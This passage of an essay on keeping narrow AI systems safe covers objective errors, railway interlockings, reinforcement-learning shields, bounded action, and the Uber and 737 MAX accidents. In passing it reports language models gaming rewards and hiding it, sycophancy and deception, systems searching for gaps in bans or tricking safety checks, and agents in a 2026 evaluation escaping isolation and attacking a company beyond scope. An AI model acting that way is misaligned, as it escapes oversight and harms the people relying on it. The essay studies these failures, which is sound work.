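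However, the simulated system must optimise as hard as the one that will control the trains. Suppose a one-in-a-million crash scores 0.1 more than every other state, and the other states all score the same. At k = 50 the crash happens in about one in 6,700 runs, so a short test would probably miss it, but at k = 200 it happens in 99.8% of runs. Upgrading the search can therefore make an unchanged objective dangerous. Engineers can avoid this problem by forbidding the crash state outright, which makes its score irrelevant.

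Theorem 4.2 is more encouraging, though less reassuring than it sounds, because its definition of "catastrophic" is demanding. If people do consider some states perfect, and their values take at least three different levels, then a catastrophic objective must be wrong about all the perfect states and at least one more. A task with many perfect outcomes therefore seems to tolerate many errors. But if people rated the state with no delay 1.0, and the objective also gave the crash 1.0, the two would tie. Some optimisers would always choose the safe state, so the objective would not count as catastrophic, yet the Boltzmann optimiser would still crash the trains about half the time, as the controller that minimised recorded lateness did.

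Speeds and distances vary continuously, so driving falls under Theorem 5.1 instead. States are now points in a space with n dimensions, and both f and g are continuous functions that reach 0 and 1. The designers sample states from some probability density and accept the objective if

Pr[ |g(x) − f(x)| > α ] < β,

which means that it rarely differs from human values by more than a tolerance α. For every f, and for every α and β between 0 and 1, some catastrophic objective passes. It follows human values closely almost everywhere but has a thin spike at the worst state, where its score shoots up to 1. However strict the test, the designers of the spike could make it thinner. A finite domain allows an exact copy of human values, at least in principle, while in a continuous one no test of this kind can rule out the spike.

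Neth had pointed out that an objective can also fail without leaving anything out, for instance by adding up the right attributes with the wrong weights. Cross and colleagues prove a result about such objectives. Let U be human utility over the attributes, let the possible combinations of attributes be bounded, and let Ξ be the combinations from which no attribute can rise unless another falls. By Theorem 6.1, an η-catastrophic objective that rewards all the same attributes exists if and only if

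there is some s* in Ξ with U(s*) ≤ η.

They give the example of a restaurant system whose objective includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. If it trades one for the other at the wrong rate, it may serve as many meals as possible and satisfy nobody. Likewise, an objective for the website that rewards all four attributes can still lead to 10 units of revenue and none of the other three, for a utility of 10. The earlier objective ignored two attributes and ended at 14.1. Including everything people value in the objective therefore doesn't guarantee a better result.

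Cross and colleagues point out that these theorems prove that catastrophic objectives exist, but not that they are likely. Estimating the likelihood would require a probability distribution over the objectives that a design process might produce. They also note that machine learning tends to favour simple functions, and they call the spike in their proof unnatural. The estimate can be easy for the junction. Suppose an engineer copies the four human values but replaces one of them, chosen at random, with a random number between 0 and 1. The crash gets the top score only if the error falls on the crash state and the number exceeds 0.9, which has a probability of one in 40. That is far too high for a railway, but disaster is far from certain, and a second engineer who checks the four numbers will nearly always catch the mistake.

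The worst possible outcome may also be the wrong standard for measuring catastrophe. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that it describes what a malicious system would achieve, whereas the usual worry is about harm as a by-product. They instead use two reference points: baseline value, which is what people would get if nobody deployed the system, and orthogonal value, which is what people would get from a course of events unrelated to their preferences. The further the system moves people from baseline value towards orthogonal value, the more catastrophic its performance.

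A careful objective does little good in a system too weak to pursue it. Suppose that human signallers used to achieve an expected value of 0.87 at the junction, and that switches set at random, worth 0.50, represent the unrelated course of events. At k = 1, the controller with the false crash score already loses the signallers' entire advantage over random switches. But a controller with perfectly accurate values and the same low power loses about 70% of it, because it still crashes the trains 14% of the time.

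### Specification gaming

Specification gaming occurs when a system scores well on its written objective in a way that its designers didn't want. It is common enough among simple learners that Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2020), cited by Cross and colleagues, collected anecdotes about it from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures. These anecdotes show that gaming can happen without a broad model of the world, but they can't show how often it happens, because researchers don't usually collect stories about objectives that worked.

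Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider content ranking perhaps the clearest case outside the laboratory. Ranking systems often optimise measures of engagement. In their view, the difference between engagement and time well spent has contributed to clickbait, misinformation, addiction and polarisation. They offer this as background without testing it, and the effects of a ranking system are hard to separate from what its users would have done anyway. Still, such a system has a narrow task and a single kind of action, and the harms they list all concern things its objective left out.

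Experiments also show the pattern in the junction table, where the same error does more harm as optimisation gets stronger. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), which compares AI agents with human agents such as company directors and lawyers, quotes a 2022 finding by Pan and colleagues that more capable agents often achieved a higher written reward but a lower true reward than less capable ones. Neth cites Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), who trained systems against a simplified reward model and found that the true reward rose at first and then declined, as in the website example. Improving a narrow system's search without revisiting its objective can therefore make the system worse.

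The 2025 cases cited by Neth and by Cross and colleagues involve language models, which have broad models of the world even when their task is narrow. Neth reports that such models exploit their rewards in coding and problem solving and hide that they are doing so. He also reports that models trained on human feedback become sycophantic and deceptive because users like it. The second case depends on being able to predict what will please people. A junction controller can't do that, so it can't get a high score this way, although it could still get one through the crash.

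### Where a fixed objective is enough

In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) says that closed specifications are "often adequate" for tools that are bounded, task-specific and externally monitored. This is a useful concession because he is otherwise a critic of such specifications. He argues that no fixed statement of human values will keep a highly capable, autonomous system aligned with them, for three reasons. Facts about what people choose cannot settle what they ought to choose. Human values conflict and have no common scale, so any formula must suppress some of the conflicts. And a fixed statement will stop fitting a world that the system itself keeps changing. He thinks the trouble begins when a specification stops responding to the process it governs.

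He states this in his introduction without much argument, but his three reasons suggest why it might be true. None of them applies to chess. People made up the rules, so nobody has to infer from players' behaviour what should count as winning. Wins, draws and losses fit on one scale, and playing more games doesn't change what checkmate means.

At the junction, somebody decided that delaying train 2 is worth 0.7 and delaying train 1 only 0.4, and the passengers on train 2 may disagree. This is a real conflict of values, but safety doesn't depend on who is right. If the two numbers were swapped, the controller would still send both trains straight on, and the crash would still rank last. Designers can leave much moral disagreement unsettled if everyone involved agrees which outcomes are intolerable and the objective reliably ranks those outcomes below the rest.

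Post ranking has no such protection. People disagree about which posts are harmful, and the system changes the material it ranks, because writers learn what it promotes and produce more of it. A click that once showed interest may later show only that a headline was misleading. Spizzirri considers frequent retraining on new preferences a step in the right direction, but points out that the system still optimises a fixed target between updates.

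External monitoring matters even for a system that changes nothing around it, because other people may change its surroundings. Suppose the railway company opens a temporary footpath across the track that a turning train uses. Both states that cause a delay now carry a risk to pedestrians, but their scores in the controller's table are still 0.7 and 0.4. The numbers were all correct when the engineers wrote the table, but someone who knows about the footpath now has to change them.

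## Constraints that hold whatever the objective says

The railway company could prevent the crash without changing any score in the controller's table, by fitting a lock that holds one switch straight whenever the other one turns. The lock is a constraint, a rule that excludes certain states or actions however well they score on the objective. Engineers can also add a penalty to the objective, which lowers the score of a bad state but leaves the system able to choose it.

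### Penalties and locks

Suppose the engineers have scored the crash 1.0 by mistake and the other three states correctly. They then subtract a penalty of 0.5 from the state in which both trains turn. Starting from equal odds, a Boltzmann optimiser with power k crashes the trains this often:

| | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash scored 1.0, no penalty | 25% | 31% | 70% |
| Crash scored 1.0, penalty of 0.5 | 25% | 22% | 1.6% |
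| Crash scored 2.0, penalty of 0.5 | 25% | 43% | 99.7% |
| Any score, with the lock | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The penalty works well if the system optimises hard and the error is small. If the error is too big for the penalty to cancel, hard optimisation makes a crash almost certain. A weak optimiser hardly responds to the penalty. The lock works in every case because it excludes the crash, so the worst outcome any objective can lead to is a delay to train 1, which people value at 0.4.

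A much larger penalty comes closer to a lock. Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023), in *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, suggest how large it should be. If R_max is the most a system can earn from its task, and p is the highest chance of a violation that people will tolerate, the penalty should be R_max ÷ p. For a controller that can earn at most 1, and a public that tolerates a one-in-a-million chance of a crash, the penalty is a million. Any riskier plan then costs more than it could gain. (Bajgar and Horenovsky actually describe p as the probability that the system respects the rule, but a p close to 1 would give a penalty barely larger than the reward, which wouldn't deter a gamble.)

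The formula needs a reward with an upper limit. Bajgar and Horenovsky imagine a system that maximises its owner's happy descendants, a number with no obvious limit. Designers could cap the reward by scoring 100 descendants as 90 and 1,000 as 99. But the system would then prefer a 50% chance of 100 descendants to a 25% chance of 1,000, and the owner might not. Most narrow tasks have a natural cap, but a software fault that pushes a score above it can still outweigh the penalty. Such a fault has no effect on the lock.

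### The interlocking

Railways have used such locks since the nineteenth century. A system called an interlocking controls a railway's signals and switches, and it should show a green light only when a train can safely proceed. *Why does it fail?* (2026), a paper on explaining failed safety proofs, describes how engineers state this requirement. They divide the track into routes, each running from one signal to the next, and define which pairs of routes conflict because two trains can't safely use them at once. The paper's small example has eight routes and therefore 28 pairs.

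The requirement isn't specific to any track layout. Engineers combine it with a description of their own tracks and a model of their own interlocking, so one short rule can cover even the 40-switch junction.

Engineers can then check the interlocking with a model checker, a program that explores the states a system can reach. In the usual method, described in *Verification of interlocking systems using statistical model checking* (2016), engineers model the interlocking and translate each dangerous situation into a safety property, and the model checker confirms that no reachable state violates any of these properties. The paper proposes a method that needs less computation because it simulates mainly the scenarios that are likely in practice. This gives a weaker guarantee, although the paper includes importance splitting, a sampling technique for rare events.

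*Verification of railway interlocking systems* (2015) reports a check of 137 safety properties on an interlocking of realistic size. The check leaves out properties such as "any train entering a route will eventually leave it", which take more effort to verify. An interlocking that kept every signal red forever would pass all the safety checks. Suppose the junction controller can also hold trains at a red light, and the company still scores it by the lateness that the next station records. A train that never arrives has no recorded lateness, so the controller may hold it forever. The interlocking keeps the flaw in the objective from causing a fatal crash, but it doesn't prevent this delay.

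Industry has been cautious about relying on these proofs. *Industrial-Strength Verification of Solid State Interlocking Programs* (Iliasov, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) describes SafeCap, a tool that automatically verifies the data that signalling engineers write. That year, engineers used it to supplement manual checks and tests, and its developers were still preparing the case for letting it replace some of those checks and tests.

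### Shields for systems that learn

A railway controller can follow fixed rules, but many newer systems use reinforcement learning, which means they try actions and repeat the ones that bring reward. Such a system may have to cause accidents before it learns to avoid them. A shield is software that blocks the system's unsafe actions during training and afterwards. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), an early paper on the method, points out that the shield doesn't depend on how the learner works inside, so a simple rule can control a complicated learner. The method's main drawback is that somebody must first supply an approximate model of which actions are unsafe.

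Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, describe software that builds shields in these steps:

1. Engineers write a model of the environment. It lists the states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. They keep only the details that matter for safety.
2. They write a safety rule that names the unsafe states, and choose a threshold δ, the highest acceptable risk.
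3. The software computes the risk of every action a in every state s. The safe set for a state contains the actions whose risk is no more than δ.
4. While the learner runs, the shield either offers it only the safe actions or replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one.

The formula in the third step is

risk(s, a) = the sum of P(s′ | s, a) · m(s′) over all next states s′,

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. The term m(s′) is the lowest probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from s′, assuming that the learner acts as safely as possible from then on. Suppose a robot beside a pool of lava has a 10% chance of slipping in if it walks along the edge, and is out of danger otherwise. The risk is 0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · 0 = 0.1, so a shield with a threshold of 0.01 forbids the walk. If no action meets the threshold, the shield allows only the least risky ones.

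Pranger and Könighofer tested this on a grid with lava and slippery tiles. The learner received a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for falling into the lava. They averaged results over five training runs for each of two shield thresholds, 0.01 and 0.001, and for a learner without a shield. Both shielded learners earned high rewards early in training and rarely fell in. The unshielded one also learned to earn a reasonable reward, but it kept falling in throughout training despite the penalty.

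In a second test, the learner had to avoid an opponent that patrolled the grid. The shield had a threshold of zero and assumed the opponent would always make the worst possible move for the learner. The shielded learner soon reached the goal and kept avoiding capture, while the unshielded one never learned to avoid the opponent effectively.

A shield can slow learning. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that its shielded learner was safe throughout training and testing, and reached the top reward of 1, or nearly 1, in four of its environments. But it learned much more slowly in the two where it had to cross a bridge or walk round some lava, because the direct route was too dangerous. A shield also can't create a safe option where none exists. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes randomly generated environments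 where so many actions risk leading to a trap that full safety may be impossible.

### When the model has the wrong probabilities

These guarantees hold only if the model is right. Engineers often have to estimate its probabilities from data, and a small sample can miss a danger. If an action causes an accident 5% of the time, there is a 60% chance that ten trials will show no accidents. A shield that uses the observed rate as the true probability would then assign the action zero risk.

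*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces each estimated probability with a range and computes the risk for the worst values in it. If an action causes no accidents in ten trials, a 95% range of this kind runs from zero to about 31%, so the shield treats the action as dangerous. After 20,000 trials without an accident, the top of the range is about 0.02%.

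They compared the two approaches in two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid with bombs and the game Pac-Man. They took between 10 and 20,000 samples of each action in each state and built their ranges with 95% overall confidence. Shields based on single estimates often missed the required safety level with small and moderate samples. The robust shields met it, but earned less reward until they had plenty of data. In some cases the ranges were so wide at first that no shield could meet the requirement. Each test used only 15 episodes with each of three random seeds, far too few to measure rare accidents, so the case for the robust shields depends mostly on the proof.

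A robust shield can also limit total risk. If each action is allowed a 1% risk, a learner that takes that risk a hundred times has a 63% chance of an accident. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues instead give the learner a risk budget for the whole run. Each action has to leave enough of the budget to cover the risks that remain, so the total chance of a violation stays within it.

Neither method helps with a danger missing from the model. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues note that, without further assumptions, no number of samples can prove that an unseen transition is impossible. They therefore assume either that engineers know which transitions can happen or that every possible transition has a known minimum probability. Someone must still choose what counts as a state. The junction model has no state for a worker on the track, so better estimates of its existing probabilities won't protect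 her.

### A safe distance between cars

Nobody can fit a lock between two cars, so a constraint on driving has to concern how the cars move. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, who imagined the driverless cars that got rid of their passengers, had earlier proposed one in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They called it Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. Part of it is a formula for the smallest safe gap d between a car and the car in front:

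d = v_r·t + a·t²/2 + (v_r + a·t)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max),

or zero if the result is negative. The symbols mean:

- v_r is the speed of the rear car, and v_f is the speed of the front car.
- t is the rear car's response time.
- a is the most that the rear car might accelerate during that time.
- b_min is the least braking that the rear car will apply once it responds.
- b_max is the hardest that the front car can brake.

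The formula describes a bad moment. The front car brakes as hard as it can while the rear car is still speeding up, and the rear car then brakes only moderately. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car travels before it stops, and the last term is the distance the front car travels. If both cars are doing 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with t = 1 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s², then

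d = 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres.

When the gap is shorter than this, the rear car has to brake. The rule includes nothing about journey times, comfort or passengers. The cars that drove away empty could obey it perfectly, and they would be much safer for everyone else on the road than cars that broke it.

The guarantee holds only if the numbers in the formula are right. If the road is wet and the rear car can brake at only 3 m/s² instead of 4, a car that started with a gap of 56.5 metres would hit the stationary front car at 11 metres per second, about 40 km/h. The formula also assumes that the front car can't stop faster than its brakes allow. If the front car hit a parked lorry and stopped instantly, the safe gap would have been 81.5 metres.

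### Crash records and the Uber death

In the peer-reviewed paper *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) estimate that Waymo's driverless taxis had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. They also estimate 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections.

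These differences are large, but they come from Waymo's own researchers and depend on estimates of how often human drivers crash. Americans have roughly one road death per 80 million miles, so 56.7 million miles is too few to compare death rates. The study also can't separate the effect of hard rules from that of good sensors, careful choice of streets or a driver that never gets tired. It is still good evidence that a system with a narrow task can drive with less harm than people do, and nothing in it suggests that the system needs to care about people to do so.

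A rule about pedestrians can't protect someone the car fails to recognize as a pedestrian. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019), in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, found that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the system discarded its record of her previous movements and so failed to predict her path.

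The system recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, but Uber had programmed it to wait a second before braking hard in such cases, to avoid false alarms. The Board found that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also blamed Uber's inadequate safety procedures and poor supervision of operators.

Shields have the same weak point. Pranger and Könighofer's software needs a translation function that turns sensor readings into a state of the model, for which the shield looks up the safe actions. In their grid world, the software generates the model from the environment, so the model always matches it. On a road at night, a shield with flawless rules can still look up the wrong state. Railways have less trouble with this because equipment in the track detects trains, which are heavy, made of metal and confined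 to rails.

### Guaranteed-safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, proposes extending this kind of engineering to far more capable systems, using three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. In the interlocking, the world model is the track layout, the specification is the ban on conflicting routes, and the verifier is the model checker.

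Critics doubt that the pattern will extend very far. Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that a proof is always about a model, and that models of things like the human body are much too rough to support strong guarantees about the physical world. Defenders can reply that the world model can include its own uncertainty, as the robust shields do with their ranges. But a wide enough range makes a shield forbid everything, which already happened in some of the Pac-Man tests with small samples.

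Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme Dalrymple led, but the working examples from 2026 are much more modest. Pranger and Könighofer's software has all three parts, but it has to list every state individually, which limits it to small environments. They hope to remove that limit with methods that handle many states together. In a survey of safety techniques in *Positive Alignment* (2026), Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues describe formal verification as an attempt to prove only "certain aspects" of a model's behaviour. So far the approach has worked best where the world model can be small, which suits narrow systems much better than the general ones it was designed for.

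### Gaps in the list

An interlocking needs a correct list of forbidden states, and the list may have gaps. Laukkonen and colleagues argue that listing and banning harms gets harder as systems gain intelligence and a wider choice of actions. A capable system may also search for the gaps. Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, gives the example of an AI that is forbidden to kill people and instead makes their lives so miserable that they kill themselves. Bajgar and Horenovsky discuss the same difficulty as the "nearest unblocked strategy" problem, in which a system finds the technically permitted plan closest to the forbidden one.

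Their remedy is to forbid violations of general rights instead of listing particular harms. They choose negative rights, such as the rights to life and property, which protect people from interference. They leave out positive rights, such as a right to education, which entitle people to receive something, because they see no reason why every AI system should have to provide it. They define a behaviour as respecting human rights if a particular system of courts would judge that it does. An advanced AI would learn to predict those judgments and drop any plan that the courts were too likely to rule against.

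A right to life covers the track worker even if no engineer thought of her, but the junction controller can't use that right because it can't represent her or the concept of a court. Bajgar and Horenovsky accept that some systems could not learn to recognise rights in general and would not need to. They suggest that simpler systems could follow a formal rule sufficient to respect a right. For example, a machine that can injure people only by getting close to them will not injure them if it always stays a certain distance away. The designers then do the moral reasoning before the machine runs. They ask how each output could kill or injure someone, and for the junction they should consider people on the line as well as other trains.

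How designers attach the constraint partly determines whether the system will look for gaps in it. Barrington suggests training two modules, a maximiser that proposes actions and a vetoer that rejects any with an unacceptable risk. The maximiser can affect the world only through the vetoer, so he expects it to learn that forbidden acts are worthless. Bajgar and Horenovsky warn against a similar arrangement, because a system that treats the safety check as an obstacle has an incentive to trick it. They would make respect for rights part of what the system optimises.

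For narrow systems, Barrington's arrangement seems better. A junction controller can only request routes, and the interlocking checks each request against the same fixed table, however many requests it receives. The controller may find a gap in the table by accident, but it can't make the interlocking misread the table. Bajgar and Horenovsky's warning matters much more when the vetoer is a learned model, since a maximiser that searches widely may find an input the vetoer misjudges.

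### Small risks

Absolute rules are hard to apply when outcomes are uncertain. A ban on acts that are certain to kill would allow very dangerous ones, while a ban on any risk of killing would stop all trains and cars. Barrington proposes multiplying the seriousness of breaking a duty by its probability, then rounding the result to the nearest multiple of some number that suits the context. The system compares these rounded amounts first, and considers ordinary benefits only if they tie. The chance of killing someone on a drive to the supermarket rounds to zero, so the drive is allowed if it is worthwhile. The same tiny chance of killing a billion people does not round to zero, because the seriousness is far greater.

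This leads to some odd choices. In one of Barrington's examples, Ronnie has a duty not to kill but no duty to save lives. He points a revolver at Amber, and one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the loaded chamber is next, pulling the trigger would kill her but save many other people. If an empty chamber is next, pulling it would only frighten her. Ronnie shouldn't pull the trigger if he knows whether the next chamber is loaded, because he would either certainly kill Amber or frighten her for nothing. Yet if he doesn't know, and a 1% risk of killing her rounds to zero, he should pull it, since he might save many lives.

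Decision theorists usually consider this irrational. It breaks the sure-thing principle, which holds that if you should do the same thing whichever way a fact turns out, you should do it without knowing the fact. Barrington replies that an absolutist can do this without failing by its own standards, because it never judged acts only by their outcomes. He also argues that the system won't unlearn the rule through experience if training punishes risky acts even when they turn out well. For example, it would lose reward for prescribing a headache pill with a 50% chance of killing the patient, even if the patient survives.

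Repetition is the more practical difficulty for narrow systems. A controller that takes a one-in-a-million risk of crashing with each decision has a 63% chance of at least one crash in a million decisions. Barrington recognises this and suggests making the rounding finer as the system takes more risks. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' budget is a more precise answer because it limits the total risk from the start.

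### Who decides what to forbid

A list of forbidden states also contains moral judgments. Laukkonen and colleagues say that safety rules have a "hidden value system", because people who talk only about safety easily forget that they have decided what counts as harm. They note that few people object when an AI refuses to explain how to build a bomb, but the same AI may help optimise a factory farm, which many people consider wrong. They add that these built-in values are usually fixed and reflect a single culture.

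Bajgar and Horenovsky reply that people need to agree only on certain protections, not on the reasons for them. Almost every country protects life, physical safety and property to some extent, even though people disagree widely about religion, politics and what makes a good life. A political process would decide which rights to include, and could later add others, such as rights for animals. This is a fair answer for the worst harms, but it doesn't help with the factory farm, where people disagree about whose suffering matters.

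Barrington's case for absolute bans depends even less on moral agreement. Suppose an AI tries to kill millions of innocent people. Either we want it to, or something has gone wrong with the AI, and the second explanation is far more likely. If the chance that we would want it is one in a million, and the chance of a fault is one in a hundred, a fault is 10,000 times more likely. When the ban blocks such an action, it is therefore almost always blocking a mistake. The argument applies equally to a controller that tries to crash two trains, but it gives little support to a ban on something that people often want.

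Bans on serious harm can also block helpful actions. An interlocking that keeps trains apart, for example, will also stop a rescue train from approaching a train on fire. Railways therefore let signallers authorise a driver to pass a red signal at low speed under special procedures. The people who can override the interlocking understand why this case is different, so that understanding doesn't have to be built into the system.

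The least visible value judgments are often in the numbers. Lowering b_min in the formula for the gap between cars makes the gap longer and following cars safer, but fewer cars fit on the road. Bajgar and Horenovsky calculate that Americans accepted about 1.3 deaths for every 10,000 registered vehicles in 2018, and suggest that some advanced AI systems might do far better. Somebody has to choose the figure for each system, and a commuter, a taxi company and a child who walks to school may want different ones.

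## Bounded action: limiting what the system can do

An interlocking keeps trains apart only if somebody has correctly listed which routes conflict. The railway company could take a cruder approach by removing the motor from switch 1 and bolting the switch in the straight position. The controller could then produce only aa, which people value at 0.9, and ab, which they value at 0.7. Nobody would have to list the dangerous combinations, and the worst remaining outcome would be better than the 0.4 that the interlocking still allows. But the controller couldn't turn train 1 even when a fallen tree blocked the straight line.

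The bolt is an example of bounded action, a limit on what a system is able to do. A bound removes an ability altogether, whereas a constraint forbids the system from using an ability it still has, usually in particular circumstances. A shield has to identify the system's current state before it can forbid anything, but a bound applies in every state, so it depends much less on good sensors. A delivery robot that weighs 20 kilograms and can't exceed walking pace is unlikely to kill a pedestrian, even if it fails to recognize her as a person.

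*Limited AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2017) describes a similar approach for broader systems. A system with a limited task may need only limited material and cognitive powers. Its designers can then decide not to run a dangerous search, which is easier than making sure it returns the right answer.

Limiting a system's actions makes it safe only if it also limits the effects of those actions. Small actions can add up, people can misuse an output that does nothing by itself, and several bounded systems can together cause harm that none could cause alone.

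### Kinds of bound and the evidence for them

Engineers often defend a system with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, reviewed 112 studies and classified the claims that such arguments make. They call a claim capability-limited if safety depends on something the system can't do. (Their "constrained" claims are about operating conditions, for example that a system is safe when authorised staff use it with text from internal sources.)

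Some capability-limited claims are control-based, meaning they depend on barriers engineers build around the system, while others are intrinsic and depend on the system's own make-up. For all of them, Lee and colleagues recommend inspecting the mechanism, formally verifying it where possible, and red-teaming it by having testers try to defeat it. The table suggests what that would involve for each bound. Its last row adds time and resources, for which Lee and colleagues have no category.

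| Bound | What the system can't do | Evidence that would support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Actuators | Send direct commands to equipment | An inspection of every connection between the system's outputs and a motor, valve or switch |
| Access | Reach outside networks or databases | The network's configuration, and determined attempts to get out |
| Tools | Run programs that aren't on an approved list | Tests that other programs fail to run, and a review of what the approved ones can do together |
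| Outputs | Produce anything except, say, text | An inspection of the output channel, and a study of what people could do with the text |
| Knowledge | Retrieve or deduce facts outside an approved set | Hostile questioning, and attempts to restore the missing knowledge by further training |
| Goals | Start tasks or change its own settings without an instruction | An inspection of its memory and scheduling, and logs from long runs |
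| Time and resources | Act for longer, or more often, than its allowance | A timer or counter outside the system, and tests that nothing resets it by accident |

An engineer can almost settle the claim about actuators by tracing every wire from the junction controller and confirming that none reaches switch 1. A claim about access is harder to establish because it covers every way out of the system, including ones nobody has thought of. Lee and colleagues deduce, as a simple example, that a system with no external network access can't leak sensitive data. This follows only if the system has no other outlet, such as a user who pastes its answers into an email.

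A system can also break out of its own isolation. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. Großmann quotes one agent that described the attack as outside the intended scope and then continued because its peers were doing it. These agents had far broader abilities than a narrow system, but the case is a good reason to test the limits on a system's access by trying to break them, as well as by reading the configuration.

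Limits on outputs may not prevent a system's most important effects. Großmann imagines a model that must build a secure chat program without attacking any software. It finds an unknown flaw in a widely used encryption library and avoids the faulty function. The model has attacked nothing, but its odd workaround may show an attacker where the flaw is.

Intrinsic claims are strongest for systems that are narrow by construction. One of Lee and colleagues' example arguments is that a system can't cause serious harm no matter how anyone modifies or uses it, and a simple chess program comes close to that standard. They also count trained refusals, but these are closer to a constraint than to a bound, because a model may still be able to do what it refuses to do. Großmann cites a 2026 study by Dev and colleagues, which found that removing safety training from openly released models was easier than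 increasing their biological capabilities.

It is hard to make a general system truly unable to do something, because its skills often aren't in separate parts that designers can weaken one at a time. Yudkowsky adds that more power helps with almost any task, so designers would have to intervene in many different places to stop the system from acquiring it. The junction controller has neither problem, since its abilities come from a table and two motors.

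A control-based argument also has to show that nobody will remove the barrier later. This requires evidence collected while the system is in use, but Lee and colleagues found that at most a tenth of the studies linked their claims to monitoring and governance after deployment.

### Repeated actions: the Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push its nose up when it was already flying at a steep angle to the oncoming air. Boeing countered this with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which was conventional flight-control software that did not learn, but was narrow. It took in a few measurements, including speed, flap position and the angle of the oncoming air. Its only action was to move the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail that lowers or raises the nose.

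Boeing limited how far MCAS could move the stabiliser in one activation. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian account of the first crash, gives the limits as 0.6 degrees at high speed and 2.5 degrees at low speed. The stabiliser's full range was 17.1 degrees. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but using the switches also reset MCAS. If the measured angle of attack was still too high five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabiliser again from its current position.

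Suppose each activation moves the stabiliser b degrees and the pilots reverse c of them. After n activations, the stabiliser is n · (b − c) degrees from its starting position. If b is 2.5 and the pilots reverse 2 degrees each time, ten activations leave it 5 degrees out. Seven full, uncorrected activations would add up to 17.5 degrees, more than the stabiliser's whole range. Because the system's limit applied only to each activation, the total movement was limited only by the stabiliser's physical stops.

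On 29 October 2018, one of the two angle sensors on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the other, and MCAS used the faulty one. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes more than 20 automatic nose-down movements in about the last six minutes of the recorded sequence. The pilots countered them, but not fully at the end. KNKT reports that a pilot was eventually pulling the control column with 103 pounds (47 kilograms) of force and still couldn't hold altitude. All 189 people on board died.

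Another crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault on its previous flight. They survived by cutting power to the stabiliser's motor, but KNKT found that they took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand the problem. Boeing had followed official guidance that assumed a response within three seconds.

On 10 March 2019, the sensors on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 disagreed by 59 degrees. The crew apparently cut power to the stabiliser after MCAS had activated twice, while the stabiliser was still out of place, and later restored it. MCAS then activated again and the aircraft dived, killing all 157 people on board. The total can therefore become fatal in fewer than 20 repetitions.

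Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated false activations and judged them no worse than a single one, because they assumed that pilots would fully correct each movement before the next. In the simulator, they tested a false activation only up to 0.6 degrees, although the limit at low speed was 2.5 degrees. They also left out the faulty sensor reading and the confusing alarms it would set off. On this basis, Boeing rated the hazard as "major", the second mildest of four categories, so it didn't have to carry out the more rigorous failure analyses.

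Boeing had also weakened an older bound. In earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column stopped automatic nose-down movement of the stabiliser. MCAS had to work while pilots were pulling back, so Boeing disabled this protection whenever MCAS was active.

The repair limited how far MCAS can move the stabiliser in total. According to FAA (2020), the US aviation regulator, MCAS now compares both sensors and activates only once each time the measured angle becomes too high. It also stops moving the stabiliser while pilots still have enough control with the elevators, the movable flaps at the tail. This last limit matters even with the first two, because a sensor reading that kept rising and falling could count as several separate events and activate MCAS each time.

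None of these changes requires MCAS to represent passengers or care about them. Engineers had to decide how much control the pilots must keep and turn that decision into a position the software can check. A system that shared our values but received the same false reading might also have pushed the nose down, because a careful pilot does that when an aircraft is about to stall. It might have begun to doubt the reading after the third or fourth correction, but a cumulative limit would have protected the aircraft either way.

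### Harmful uses of a system's outputs

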